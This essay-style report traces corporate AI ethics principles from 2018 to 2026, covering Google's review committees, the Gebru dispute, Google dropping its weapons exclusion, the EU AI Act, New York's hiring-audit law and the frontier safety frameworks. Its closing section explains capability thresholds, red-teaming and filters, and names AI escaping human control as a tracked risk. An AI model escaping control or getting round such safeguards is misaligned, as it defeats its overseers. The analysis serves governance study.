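In September 2020 Google's cloud unit considered helping a financial firm decide whom to lend money to. The unit wanted a foothold in AI credit scoring, which it thought could become a market worth billions of dollars a year. But a committee of about 20 managers, social scientists and engineers, known internally as Lemonaid, had to review the deal, and in October it voted unanimously against it. Its members concluded that a system trained on past data risked repeating past discrimination. They had rejected three similar proposals over the previous year, and they now adopted a policy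 of declining all deals related to creditworthiness until research on bias had advanced enough.

The decision most obviously reflects Google's aim of avoiding unfair bias, which is so vague that both of the imaginary lenders described earlier could have accepted it. The committee made the aim usable by ruling out credit scoring for now, a rule that a salesperson could follow without a theory of fairness.

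Google's company-wide review council also held back new features that infer emotions from faces, partly because people in different cultures express feelings differently. A cloud committee then blocked plans to detect 13 emotions, including embarrassment and contentment. But the committee was still reviewing a service released in 2015 that sorted faces into joy, sorrow, anger and surprise. Blocking a planned feature seems to have been easier than withdrawing one that customers already used.

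IBM's board turned down a client who wanted face recognition adapted to spot fevers and face coverings early in the COVID-19 pandemic. It decided manual checks would be enough and would intrude less on privacy. Microsoft's panel debated software that could copy a voice from a short sample for more than two years, and in February 2021 it approved a full release with conditions. Microsoft has to verify that the person whose voice it copies has consented, and trained staff have to approve purchases.

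The public didn't know about these cases, so public pressure can't have decided them directly. Commercial interest may have influenced the decisions. Lending discrimination is illegal in the United States, so a biased credit model could have exposed Google's client to lawsuits, and the companies told Reuters that acting responsibly was in their financial interest. Still, Google's committee turned down business that the cloud unit wanted, which most critics of the principles would not have predicted.

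However, the companies chose which refusals to describe, and Reuters gives no figure for the deals their panels approved, so readers cannot calculate how often the panels said no. People affected by an approved project could not object, because they would not have known about the review.

### Face recognition and the police

The best-known refusals came in June 2020, after a police officer in Minneapolis killed George Floyd and protests spread across the United States. On 8 June IBM told Congress that it no longer offered general-purpose face recognition software. Two days later Amazon suspended police use of its product, Rekognition, for one year. On 11 June Microsoft said it would not sell face recognition to American police departments until a national law regulated it.

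The companies' fairness principles probably do not explain why IBM and Microsoft ended or restricted their face recognition sales in June 2020. In 2018 *Gender Shades*, by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, tested commercial software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. IBM's system was wrong for about 35% of darker-skinned women and Microsoft's for about 21%, while both were wrong for fewer than 1% of lighter-skinned men. Both companies worked on the errors but kept offering face recognition for another two years, until the public mood changed.

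The companies also gave up fairly little by making these promises. Microsoft said it was not selling the technology to American police departments, and it had already turned down at least one Californian force. Press reports at the time suggested that IBM earned little from face recognition. Amazon initially committed to a suspension of only a year, but extended it indefinitely in May 2021.

The wording of each promise determined how much it ruled out. In August 2023 The Verge reported that IBM had signed a contract worth about $70 million to build a biometrics platform for the British government, with face recognition for police and immigration officials. IBM maintained that this was consistent with its 2020 commitment, which covered "general-purpose" software. Journalists could see the contract and argue about whether the platform was "general-purpose", so outsiders could see and recognise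 a breach of this promise more easily than of most others. But they had no way to penalise IBM, even if it had broken its promise.

### An outside council that lasted nine days

Google tried to bring outsiders into its reviews. *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (Walker, 2019), published on 26 March, named eight people who would consider the hardest questions arising under the company's principles, such as face recognition and fairness in machine learning. They included a privacy economist, a philosopher, a former American diplomat and the head of a drone company. The council would meet four times that year, and Google planned to publish a summary of its discussions. The announcement gave the council no power to block a product or inspect a contract.

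The economist Alessandro Acquisti withdrew within a week, saying the council was not the "right forum" for him, as Mobile World Live reported. Google employees campaigned against another member, Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her positions on transgender rights and immigration. The drone executive's presence revived worries about military AI, according to Inquirer's *Google disbands artificial intelligence ethics board* (2019). On 4 April Google dissolved the council, writing that it "can't function as we wanted" in the current environment.

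Staff pressure had ended Google's work on Project Maven the year before. This time it helped end the council, which had been a weak check on the company. Most of the protesters probably did not want that, since their objection was to who sat on the council. Google could have replaced one or two members, but it went "back to the drawing board" and promised to find other ways of getting outside opinions. The committees that Reuters described two years later seem to have consisted entirely of Google employees.

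Dissolving the council did not breach the AI principles, in which the company had promised only "internal and external engagement". The council's members had no contractual right to a hearing. The council never wrote its report, and the public had no right to one.

### Gebru and Mitchell leave Google

Timnit Gebru, the co-author of *Gender Shades*, later joined Google and led its Ethical AI research team with Margaret Mitchell. In 2020 they and several colleagues, including the linguist Emily Bender of the University of Washington, wrote a paper on the risks of large language models, the technology behind later chatbots such as ChatGPT. They argued that training the models uses a lot of energy, that the models absorb prejudices from web text, and that readers mistake fluent output for understanding. Google was already using language models in its search engine.

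Managers told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google employees. She replied with conditions, including that Google tell her who had reviewed the paper, and said that if Google did not meet them, she would arrange a date to leave. In early December Google told her it accepted her resignation, effective immediately. Gebru says she had not resigned and that Google fired her. Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams* also calls it a firing.

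Google said the paper fell short of its standards. Jeff Dean, who led its AI research, said the paper had been submitted a day before the deadline, when reviewers needed two weeks, and that it ignored recent work on reducing energy use and bias. Members of Gebru's team answered that Google often approved papers at very short notice. Google also objected to an email in which Gebru had told colleagues that their work on diversity was making no difference.

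Google dismissed Mitchell in February 2021, saying she had broken its code of conduct and security rules by moving confidential documents and other employees' private data out of the company. According to press reports, she had used a script to search her emails for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru. Mitchell said that she had been raising concerns about race and gender inequity at the company. Both accounts may be true, since she could have broken a security rule and management could also have wanted her to leave.

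Commercial interest may well have shaped Google's reaction to the paper. Reuters reported in December 2020 that Google had introduced an extra review for "sensitive topics" and had asked some researchers to "strike a positive tone". This supports the suspicion but doesn't prove that commercial interest explains Google's reaction in this case.

Google's principles did not help settle the dispute. The company had promised to "uphold high standards of scientific excellence", which Dean could say he was enforcing, and to share knowledge, which the authors could say he was stopping them from doing.

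More than 2,000 employees signed a protest letter. Pichai apologised for the way Gebru's departure had led some staff to question their place at the company, and Google later changed some of its procedures for reviewing research. The paper still appeared in March 2021, with Gebru's name on it and Mitchell's thinly disguised, but neither researcher got her job back. Mittelstadt's warning about relying on developers' consciences looks justified here.

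### Why ethics staff could not hold up a launch

Interviews with ethics staff at other companies suggest the trouble was not limited to one dispute at Google. *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2021) reports interviews with 26 practitioners from 19 organisations. Many said ethics work began in earnest only after bad publicity or other outside pressure. It was often unclear who was accountable for a harmful product, and companies rarely rewarded people for preventing one.

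*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) drew on 25 interviews with technology workers and identified more specific obstacles. Questions about ethics threatened product teams' launch dates. Companies rewarded progress on numerical targets, but the benefit of avoiding harm is hard to measure. Frequent reorganisations broke up the working relationships that ethics staff depended on. Ethics staff mostly had to persuade product managers rather than instruct them, so raising a problem became a personal risk, especially for people from marginalised groups.

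These studies are small, and their subjects do ethics work, so they may be inclined to think they should have more authority. Product managers might have described the same meetings differently. But the findings are still consistent with the refusals at Google Cloud. Lemonaid had a formal vote before a custom deal went ahead, and saying no lost the company one customer. Few of the people in these studies had a vote, and stopping a finished product would have wasted a whole team's work.

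Microsoft's Ethics and Society team faced several of these obstacles at once. Its job was to show product designers how to apply the rules that Microsoft's central Office of Responsible AI wrote. One former employee told Platformer that "people would look at the principles" and not know how they applied. The team had about 30 engineers, designers and philosophers in 2020. In October 2022 Microsoft moved most of them elsewhere, leaving about seven.

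Platformer obtained a recording of the meeting that followed. John Montgomery, a corporate vice president, told the team that the pressure from Microsoft's leaders to get OpenAI's newest models to customers was "very very high". When an employee asked him to reconsider, he said, "I don't think I will." He also assured the staff that the team was not going away. Microsoft closed the team on 6 March 2023, as part of layoffs of 10,000 people across the company.

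Commercial interest clearly drove Microsoft's actions. The company had told investors that each percentage point of the search market it took from Google would bring in $2 billion a year, and it was adding OpenAI's models to its products as fast as it could. The ethics team had warned about one of those products, Bing Image Creator, which could imitate a living artist's style so closely that its images were hard to tell from the artist's own. The team suggested blocking artists' names as prompts and creating a marketplace for their work. Employees say Microsoft adopted neither idea before launching the tool in test countries, while Microsoft says it changed the tool to address the team's concerns.

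Microsoft replied that the Office of Responsible AI remained, that it had spent six years adding people responsible for its principles across its product teams, and that its overall investment in the work was growing. This is a fair answer to the claim that Microsoft had abandoned ethics work. Spreading specialists among product teams can be more effective than keeping them together, but those specialists then report to managers who have a launch date to meet. Microsoft's principles did not require it to keep a separate team, so its members could appeal only to the executive who was closing it.

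### Google removes its exclusions

On 4 February 2025 Google rewrote its AI principles. Love, Solon and Alba (2025) compared the page with earlier screenshots in *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles* and found that Google had removed the whole passage headed "AI applications we will not pursue", including the exclusions covering weapons and surveillance.

James Manyika and Demis Hassabis gave Google's reasons in *Responsible AI*, a blog post published the same day. They wrote that AI had grown from a niche research topic into a general-purpose technology that billions of people use, and that governments and standards bodies had since published their own frameworks. They also pointed to "a global competition taking place for AI leadership" and argued that democracies should lead it, and that companies and governments that share democratic values should build AI that "supports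 national security".

If a democracy's armed forces will use AI in any case, they may use it more safely with help from careful suppliers. A ban written for Google's products of 2018 might also have unintended effects on a model that can draft emails as well as analyse intelligence. These are serious reasons to rewrite the weapons exclusion more precisely, but they don't explain why Google also dropped its promise on surveillance that violates international norms. Competition from authoritarian countries is hardly a reason to abandon that promise.

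The new text's three "core tenets" are bold innovation, responsible development and deployment, and collaborative progress. Google still says that it will "stay consistent with" widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, which preserves part of one old exclusion in softer form. Otherwise it will assess whether a project's benefits "substantially outweigh potential risks". The 2018 principles did not extend that balancing test to weapons, but Google can now apply it to weapons work. The same post announced an update to Google's Frontier Safety Framework, a newer document about testing its most capable models for dangerous abilities.

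According to Fortune (2025), when AFP asked about the deleted promises, a Google spokesperson referred the news agency to the blog post, which did not mention them. Senator Markey's office complained in a letter to Google that the replacement language was vague. Such a letter can embarrass a company, but Google could change the page without anyone's permission.

### Defence work before and after the change

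Google responded differently to two similar Pentagon contracts while its weapons exclusion was in force. In October 2018 it decided not to bid for JEDI, a cloud computing contract worth up to $10 billion. It said it could not be sure the work would fit its AI principles, and that it lacked some of the security certifications the contract required. The Pentagon later cancelled JEDI and replaced it with the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability, which has a ceiling of $9 billion. Google won a share of that contract in December 2022. AFCEA's *Google Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability Contract* describes services at every level of classification, "from the strategic level to the tactical edge".

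Google's weapons ban was worded the same in 2018 and 2022, so it can't explain why the company avoided the first contract and accepted the second. A more likely explanation is that by 2022 Google was better qualified for government work and more interested in it, and the anger over Project Maven had faded. The ban may have been the deciding factor in 2018, but it still allowed a great deal of military business.

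Google signed a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025, five months after it dropped the exclusions. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI signed contracts with the same ceiling. Biddle (2026) obtained the paperwork through a lawsuit and reported in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* that the companies agreed to build prototypes to "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making", with uses ranging from "warfighting" to logistics.

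In April 2026 Google went further and gave the Pentagon access to its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose". The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon’s classified AI deal* quotes a clause saying the system "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But the contract gives Google no right to veto lawful government decisions, and Google agreed to help adjust its safety filters on request. The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon* reports that Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law and AI, thinks the clause has no legal force. Google also can't see how the Pentagon uses its models on those networks, so it probably wouldn't learn of a violation.

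Around 600 employees signed a letter against the deal before the news was official, and the number later rose to about a thousand. Google told staff that it "proudly" works with the military. In an interview for *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026), Laura Nolan, an engineer who had resigned over Maven, said that layoffs had weakened employees' position and that Google had closed many of the internal mailing lists they once used to organise. Competition had also changed. Several rivals had accepted similar terms, and when Anthropic refused them, the Pentagon labelled it a supply-chain risk and ordered military contractors to stop using its products. Anthropic challenged the designation in court.

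The 2018 wording probably would not have prohibited the classified deal. Google could have argued, as it presumably did about cloud services, that the "principal purpose" of a general-purpose model is not to injure people. Still, the deletion meant that by 2026 employees who objected to a project could only say that it was wrong, whereas in 2019 they could have said that it broke company policy and made management explain why it didn't. Alex Turner, a DeepMind researcher who resigned over the deal, recounts in *Why I Left Google DeepMind* that Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, insisted that the principles "haven't changed".

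Google remains somewhat reluctant to build weapons. In February 2026 it left a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice-controlled drone swarms, although its proposal had been among the successful ones. Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026) reports, based on records, that the decision followed an internal ethics review. This is consistent with the 2025 blog post, in which Google said it would consider whether a project needs custom development or uses widely available technology.

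A company can refuse a contract without a written ban, or accept one that a ban seems to discourage. Specific promises still had more effect than broad ones. Staff knew which deals to decline under "no credit scoring" and "no sales to the police", but could argue about what fairness and scientific excellence required. Even so, Google could delete its clearest exclusions without paying a fine or losing a contract. Its official reason for leaving the drone contest was a lack of "resourcing", so outsiders can't use that reason to hold it to the same decision next time.

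## How ethics principles became law, 2019 to 2026

Google could delete its exclusions because nobody outside the company had a say over them. In the European Union, one set of principles supplied much of the content of a statute, although the statute's main duties do not apply until 2027 and 2028. American cities and states passed laws on automated decisions over the same period, and their experience suggests that a legal duty can fail some of the same tests as principles published in a blog post.

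### From the guidelines to the AI Act

In April 2019, the European Commission's expert group published guidelines containing seven requirements for "trustworthy AI". Inside Privacy's *EU High-Level Working Group Publishes Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* found no apparent support in them for specific new regulation, and noted that the group had left that question to later recommendations.

In July 2019 Ursula von der Leyen, then a candidate for president of the Commission, promised AI legislation within her first 100 days. In February 2020, within that deadline, the Commission instead published a White Paper, a consultation document that comes before a bill. Stix reports that the seven requirements formed the basis of the legal obligations the White Paper proposed for "high-risk" systems. The Commission formally proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The European Parliament and national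 governments added rules for general-purpose models as they negotiated the text, and the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024.

Recital 27 of the EU AI Act lists the guidelines' seven requirements as "non-binding ethical principles", and under Recital 7 the rules for high-risk systems should take the guidelines into account. But recitals only explain a law's purpose. The duties are in the articles, which treat the seven requirements differently.

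| Requirement of 2019 | What the AI Act requires for high-risk systems |
|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Article 14 on design, Article 26 on use |
| Technical robustness and safety | Article 15 on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity; Article 9 on risk management |
| Privacy and data governance | Article 10 on training and test data; privacy stays mostly with existing data protection law |
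| Transparency | Article 13 on instructions for users; Articles 11 and 12 on documentation and logs |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | No article of its own; Article 10 requires checks for bias in data, and Article 27 makes some users assess the effects on fundamental rights |
| Societal and environmental well-being | No general duty; Article 95 encourages voluntary codes |
| Accountability | No article of its own; Article 17 covers quality management, Article 43 checks before sale, and Article 99 penalties |

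A system is high-risk if it serves a listed purpose, such as hiring, credit scoring, exam marking or policing, or if it is a safety component of a regulated product such as a medical device.

The requirements that survived best are the ones that engineers can test and document. Fairness did less well. Credit scoring is on the Act's list, so both of the imaginary lenders described earlier would have to check their data for bias and record what they did about it. But the Act doesn't say whether they should treat equal scores equally or equalize error rates. It leaves that to discrimination law, under which the second lender might have the harder case to make because it used a different cut-off for each group. Environmental well-being got the least because it was left to a voluntary code, which companies can ignore as they could in 2019.

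### Human oversight as a legal duty

The 2019 guidelines described several ways to keep people involved. A person could approve each decision, monitor the system while it ran, or decide whether and when to use it. A company could do none of these things and face no consequences.

Article 14 applies to the provider, usually the company that develops the system and sells it under its own name. The provider must design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, resist the tendency to trust it too much, interpret and override its output, and stop it. Article 26 requires the deployer, such as a bank or an employer, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. For face recognition in public places, two qualified people must confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities.

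Both companies must also keep evidence. The provider describes its oversight measures in its instructions to deployers and in a technical file, which it keeps for ten years. The deployer keeps the system's automatic logs for at least six months. If the records showed that a recruiter had reviewed 5,000 automated rejections and reversed none, an inspector would have good reason to ask how much authority the recruiter really had, though the records wouldn't prove a breach.

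The maximum fine for breaching either duty is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €2 billion could be fined up to €60 million. For smaller companies, the maximum is the lower of the two figures. The authorities can also order a system off the market.

The Act is a large improvement on the guidelines, but companies still do much of the checking themselves. Most providers of listed high-risk systems certify their own compliance, and only some biometric systems need an outside assessor. A provider can also exempt a listed system if it judges that the system poses no significant risk, for example because it performs a narrow procedural task. The provider must record the exemption in a public register. The original Act also required a short summary of the provider's reasons, but amendments in 2026 removed that requirement, so outsiders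 can see which exemption a company claimed but not why it thought the system qualified.

### The OECD's definition

The OECD principles of 2019 influenced legislation mainly through their definition of an AI system as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set. The US Congress copied this definition almost word for word into the National AI Initiative Act, which became law in January 2021 and mostly organises federal research.

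The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act defined AI using a list of programming techniques in an annex. Legislators dropped the list, and the final Act closely follows the OECD's revised definition of November 2023, under which a system "infers" from its input how to generate outputs. Colorado's 2024 AI law uses similar wording.

A common definition helps a company that sells the same product in several countries. It is also the easiest part of a set of principles to adopt, because a definition alone imposes no obligations.

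### New York City's hiring law

The first American laws on algorithmic decisions were narrow. In 2017 New York City created a task force to review the city's own automated systems. Stix notes that critics found its recommendations weak and partly blamed a lack of resources. In 2019 Illinois required employers to get applicants' consent before using AI to analyse their video interviews, but set no penalty for violations.

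New York City's next attempt, Local Law 144, looked much stronger. The city enacted it in late 2021 and began enforcing it in July 2023. It made New York the first jurisdiction in the world to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. Employers that use such software must commission an independent audit every year, post the results on their websites and tell applicants they use it. The fine is between $500 and $1,500 per violation per day.

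Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, checked what employers did in the first few months. In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched for the audits and notices of 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each, as a keen job applicant might. They and the researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices, and only 11 employers had published both. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in New York, 14 (about 5%) had posted an audit.

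The study can't show how many of the 95% of employers were breaking the law, because the law covers a tool only if it "substantially assists" or replaces human judgement. Under the city's rules, a tool does this only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers with identical software can therefore have different duties, depending on how each describes its hiring process. When an audit is missing, an outsider can't tell whether the employer has no such tool, has decided that its tool falls outside the law, or is hiding a bad result. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered their enquiries, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

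The law also gives employers a reason to avoid publishing their audit results. An audit compares how often a tool selects people from different groups. If it advances 40 of 100 men and 28 of 100 women, its impact ratio is 28 divided by 40, or 0.7. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a possible sign of discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer with a ratio of 0.7 can comply by posting the figure, but anyone who wants to sue the employer under federal law can then use it as evidence.

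Not posting an audit was probably cheaper for employers than posting one. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum fine at $547,500 a year, so an employer that saw a 1% chance of getting caught would expect to pay less than $5,500 a year. The city relied on complaints to find violations, and the researchers knew of no complaints. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits were below 0.8, but these audits may not be representative. Auditors told another research team that many tools on the market fall below 0.8, and some said clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it.

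The sample consisted mainly of employers that hire Cornell graduates, and the students could not see notices that employers sent only after someone applied. Even so, later evidence suggests that few employers published audits. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) searched for all public audits up to early November 2024, sixteen months after the law took effect, and found only 44 reports.

Enforcement did not improve much either. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises an audit that the state comptroller published in December 2025. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same material. The staff also made test calls to the city's hotline about hiring tools, and 75% never reached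 the department. The department agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints.

Local Law 144 has one advantage over the companies' principles, which is that an employer can't repeal it. Otherwise it does poorly on the four tests, because outsiders can rarely see or recognise a breach and the penalty has been mostly theoretical. It may still have had some effect, since one employer told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York to comply.

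Wright and colleagues suggested defining the law's scope by what a tool is for, regardless of how an employer says it uses the results. The EU's AI Act mostly does this. Software that profiles and ranks applicants is high-risk under the Act even if the employer says a manager makes the real decision.

### Colorado repeals its Act before it starts

Colorado's first AI Act, which Governor Jared Polis signed in May 2024, was much broader. It would have required developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination in areas such as employment, lending and housing. According to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*, it was due to take effect in February 2026 until legislators moved the date to 30 June. On 14 May 2026, before the act took effect, Polis signed a law that replaced it entirely.

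Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026) lists what the new law dropped from the old Act: the duty of care, risk management programmes, annual impact assessments and the duty to report to the attorney general within 90 days. The new law also drops a legal defence for companies that followed a recognised voluntary framework and fixed the violations they found, which would have given voluntary standards some legal weight. Mondaq's *Colorado's Proposed ADMT Rules* (2026) explains that the new law abandons the OECD-style definition of AI and instead covers technology that processes personal data to help make decisions about individuals.

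The remaining requirements are narrower but easier for an individual to use. From 1 January 2027, a company has to tell people when such technology will materially influence an important decision about them. If the decision goes against them, the company has 30 days to explain the technology's role. They can then ask for a review by a trained person who has the authority to override the system and does not simply defer to it. The company has to offer this review "to the extent commercially reasonable", which leaves it about as much discretion as Google's "appropriate". ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* gives the maximum penalty as $20,000 per violation, and only the attorney general can enforce the law.

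Even the January date is uncertain in practice. Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026) reported on 27 November that the state had adopted its final rules and that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had 28 days from their adoption to ask a federal court to block the law. A court order bars the attorney general from enforcing the law until 14 days after the court rules on that request. The US Chamber of Commerce's *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026) asked for duties to begin at least twelve months after the final rules. The attorney general's office had offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first. Two and a half years after Polis signed the original Act, no company had a duty under it or its replacement.

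### The Omnibus and the length of the wait

The EU also postponed its main duties shortly before they were due to begin. Most of the high-risk rules were to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a package of amendments, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the start to 2 December 2027 for systems on the list of high-risk uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

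The official explanation is that technical standards were late and countries had been slow to set up their supervisory authorities. This is believable and fits Mittelstadt's argument about the gap between principles and practice. For example, the Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and somebody still has to work out what that means for each kind of product. However, companies had less reason to prepare once they knew the deadline might move.

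The postponement also enlarges an exemption. A system already on the market when the duties begin does not have to comply unless its design changes significantly. A company could start selling a hiring tool in November 2027 and go on selling the same design indefinitely without complying. Software makers revise their products often, so many will probably lose the exemption, but the exemption gives them a reason to delay major changes. Systems intended for use by public authorities have to comply by August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

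Although the Omnibus was partly a retreat, it also bans, from December 2026, systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. In the cases that the European Union's AI Office supervises, it allows the Office to accept voluntary commitments from a company during an investigation and make them binding. The company can then be fined for breaking them.

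With the new dates, it is possible to calculate how long the first wave of principles took to become enforceable duties in Europe.

| Step | Date | Time since the guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| White Paper | February 2020 | 10 months |
| Commission's proposal | April 2021 | 2 years |
| AI Act in force | August 2024 | 5 years 4 months |
| First bans apply | February 2025 | 5 years 10 months |
| Original date for listed high-risk uses | August 2026 | 7 years 4 months |
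| New date for listed high-risk uses | December 2027 | 8 years 8 months |
| New date for AI in regulated products | August 2028 | 9 years 4 months |

For the listed uses, which include hiring and credit, the duties apply 8 years and 8 months after the guidelines, and any fines would come later still. The Commission took 2 years to turn the guidelines into a proposal, the legislators took another 3 years and 4 months, and companies then got 3 years and 4 months to prepare.

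### Did the principles delay the law or draft it?

In Europe, at least after 2019, the principles look more like a first draft of the law than a way for governments to have something to announce while companies carried on as before, which is roughly what Wagner feared in 2018. The Commission was working on legislation within a year of the guidelines, and four of the guidelines' seven requirements have clear counterparts in the articles of the AI Act. One of the "red lines" that the expert group had removed, on scoring citizens, also came back as a ban on social scoring.

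The timetable also limits how much delay the guidelines could have caused. If the Commission would have proposed the same law in April 2019 without them, they delayed it by two years, less than a quarter of the total wait. That estimate is probably too high, since a law of this size takes time to prepare. Counting from June 2018, when the Commission appointed the group, would add ten months. The rest of the wait came from negotiations, preparation periods and the Omnibus.

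The guidelines supplied topics and vocabulary for the EU AI Act, but the parts that make it enforceable, such as technical files, certification before sale and market inspections, come largely from European product safety law. Without the guidelines, the Commission might have written similar articles under different headings. The United States endorsed the OECD principles in 2019 and still has no comparable federal law, so agreeing on principles evidently isn't enough to produce one.

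Some evidence could help show whether the principles delayed the law or helped shape it. Commission papers from 2018 and 2019 would support the charge of delay if they showed that officials set aside a bill they were preparing until the expert group finished. Lobbying records would also support it if companies cited their own principles as a reason not to legislate, especially if officials then dropped or weakened a duty. If early drafts of the proposal took their duties from the guidelines' assessment list, that would support the claim that the principles helped shape the law. If the drafts began with product safety rules and added the ethical headings later, that would suggest that the guidelines mattered much less than the recitals imply.

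## The frontier safety commitments and how far they were kept, 2023 to 2025

On 21 July 2023, while European legislators were still negotiating the AI Act, President Biden brought seven AI companies to the White House to announce eight voluntary commitments. Over the next year, frontier developers (companies that build AI models at or near the highest level of capability) made more detailed promises. Many of the new promises named a document to publish or a test to run, so outsiders could count how many the companies had kept, which had been nearly impossible with the ethics principles.

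### Eight commitments at the White House

The seven companies were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to an archived copy of the announcement, AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). The full text is in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). The companies promised to:

1. test models by red-teaming, which means attacking them deliberately to find dangerous behaviour, with help from outside experts;
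2. share information about risks with one another and with governments;
3. protect unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that make a model work, from theft;
4. reward outsiders who find weaknesses;
5. help users recognise AI-generated sound and images, for example with watermarks;
6. publish reports on the abilities, limits and safety tests of major new models;
7. research risks to society, such as discrimination;
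8. develop AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

The last of these could have come from almost any 2018 list of AI principles, and Google's first aim was much the same. The promise to publish reports is far easier to check, because a reader can look for the reports.

Where a July 2023 commitment mentioned particular models, it covered only those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". That exempted GPT-4 and everything else already on the market, along with any future model that only matched them. Eight more companies signed in September 2023, and their text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), covered models more powerful than the signatory's own best. A company that improved its best model but still trailed a rival would have to report on it under the September wording but not the July one. The September text was looser in other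 places, such as requiring red-teaming to address biological or cyber dangers only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case". Apple became the sixteenth signatory in July 2024.

The companies said they intended the commitments to last until regulation covered "substantially the same issues", and the White House described them as only a first step towards binding obligations. This partly answers Wagner's complaint about ethics as a substitute for law, since the commitments were meant to be temporary. But the text set no date for regulation to replace them, assigned nobody to check compliance and contained no penalty. President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025 but left the commitments alone, and Congress had by then passed no comparable law.

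### From the first frameworks to Seoul

Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. In a safety framework, a frontier developer says which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if a model has them. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, had done much to popularise the idea.

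Governments also encouraged these commitments. Before the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, six companies published outlines of their safety policies, according to the UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*. At the summit, four developers agreed to let governments test their models before release, but the public had no way to check whether they did. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites a Politico report from late April 2024 that three of the four had yet to give Britain's AI Safety Institute that access.

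On 21 May 2024, at the next summit, the British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The 16 signatories included most of the White House group's largest members, along with companies from China, France, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates, and four more joined later. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text. The companies promised chiefly to publish "a safety framework focused on severe risks" by the following summit, in Paris in February 2025. They also affirmed a list of "current best practices" that follows the eight White House commitments almost item by item. This extended those commitments to companies that had never signed them, such as Samsung and Mistral.

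### How a safety framework works

A framework begins with a danger. Published frameworks mostly concern chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and AI systems that escape human control. Suppose a developer worries that its next model could help someone with a biology degree make a dangerous virus.

The developer then sets a capability threshold, the level of a dangerous ability at which the framework requires stronger safeguards or a halt. Because "dangerous knowledge of biology" would be too vague to test, the developer devises a harmless laboratory task of similar difficulty. Biology graduates with only a search engine complete 10% of the steps, and the developer sets the threshold at 40% for graduates who also have the model.

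The developer then tests the model. Tests reveal only the abilities that the testers bring out, and a better prompt or a new software tool might bring out more a month later. To allow for this, the developer sets a warning level of 30%, below the threshold. If graduates using the model complete 20% of the steps, the developer can release it with ordinary precautions and test the next model. If they complete 33%, the developer acts as though the model had crossed the threshold.

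The developer then needs two kinds of safeguard. One is security for the model weights, because a thief with a copy can remove most other protections. The other limits what customers can get from the model, for example with filters that block dangerous answers. The safeguards also need a target, so the developer requires the filters to stop 99% of attempts by hired attackers.

Finally, the developer decides whether to release the model. It can put the model on sale if the filters stop 99.5% of the attacks, but if they stop only 90%, it has to delay the release, restrict who can use the model or improve the filters. METR's *Common Elements* (2025) lists conditions for halting deployment among the standard parts of a framework, alongside thresholds, weight security and limits on use.

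In this example, an outsider with the test results could work out what the developer should do. Real frameworks are usually vaguer. The developer also chooses every number, and a threshold of 80% would make the framework almost meaningless.

### Two promises not to build

At Seoul, Google and the other signatories committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. This was the strictest clause agreed there, and it resembles Google's 2018 exclusion of technologies that cause "overall harm".

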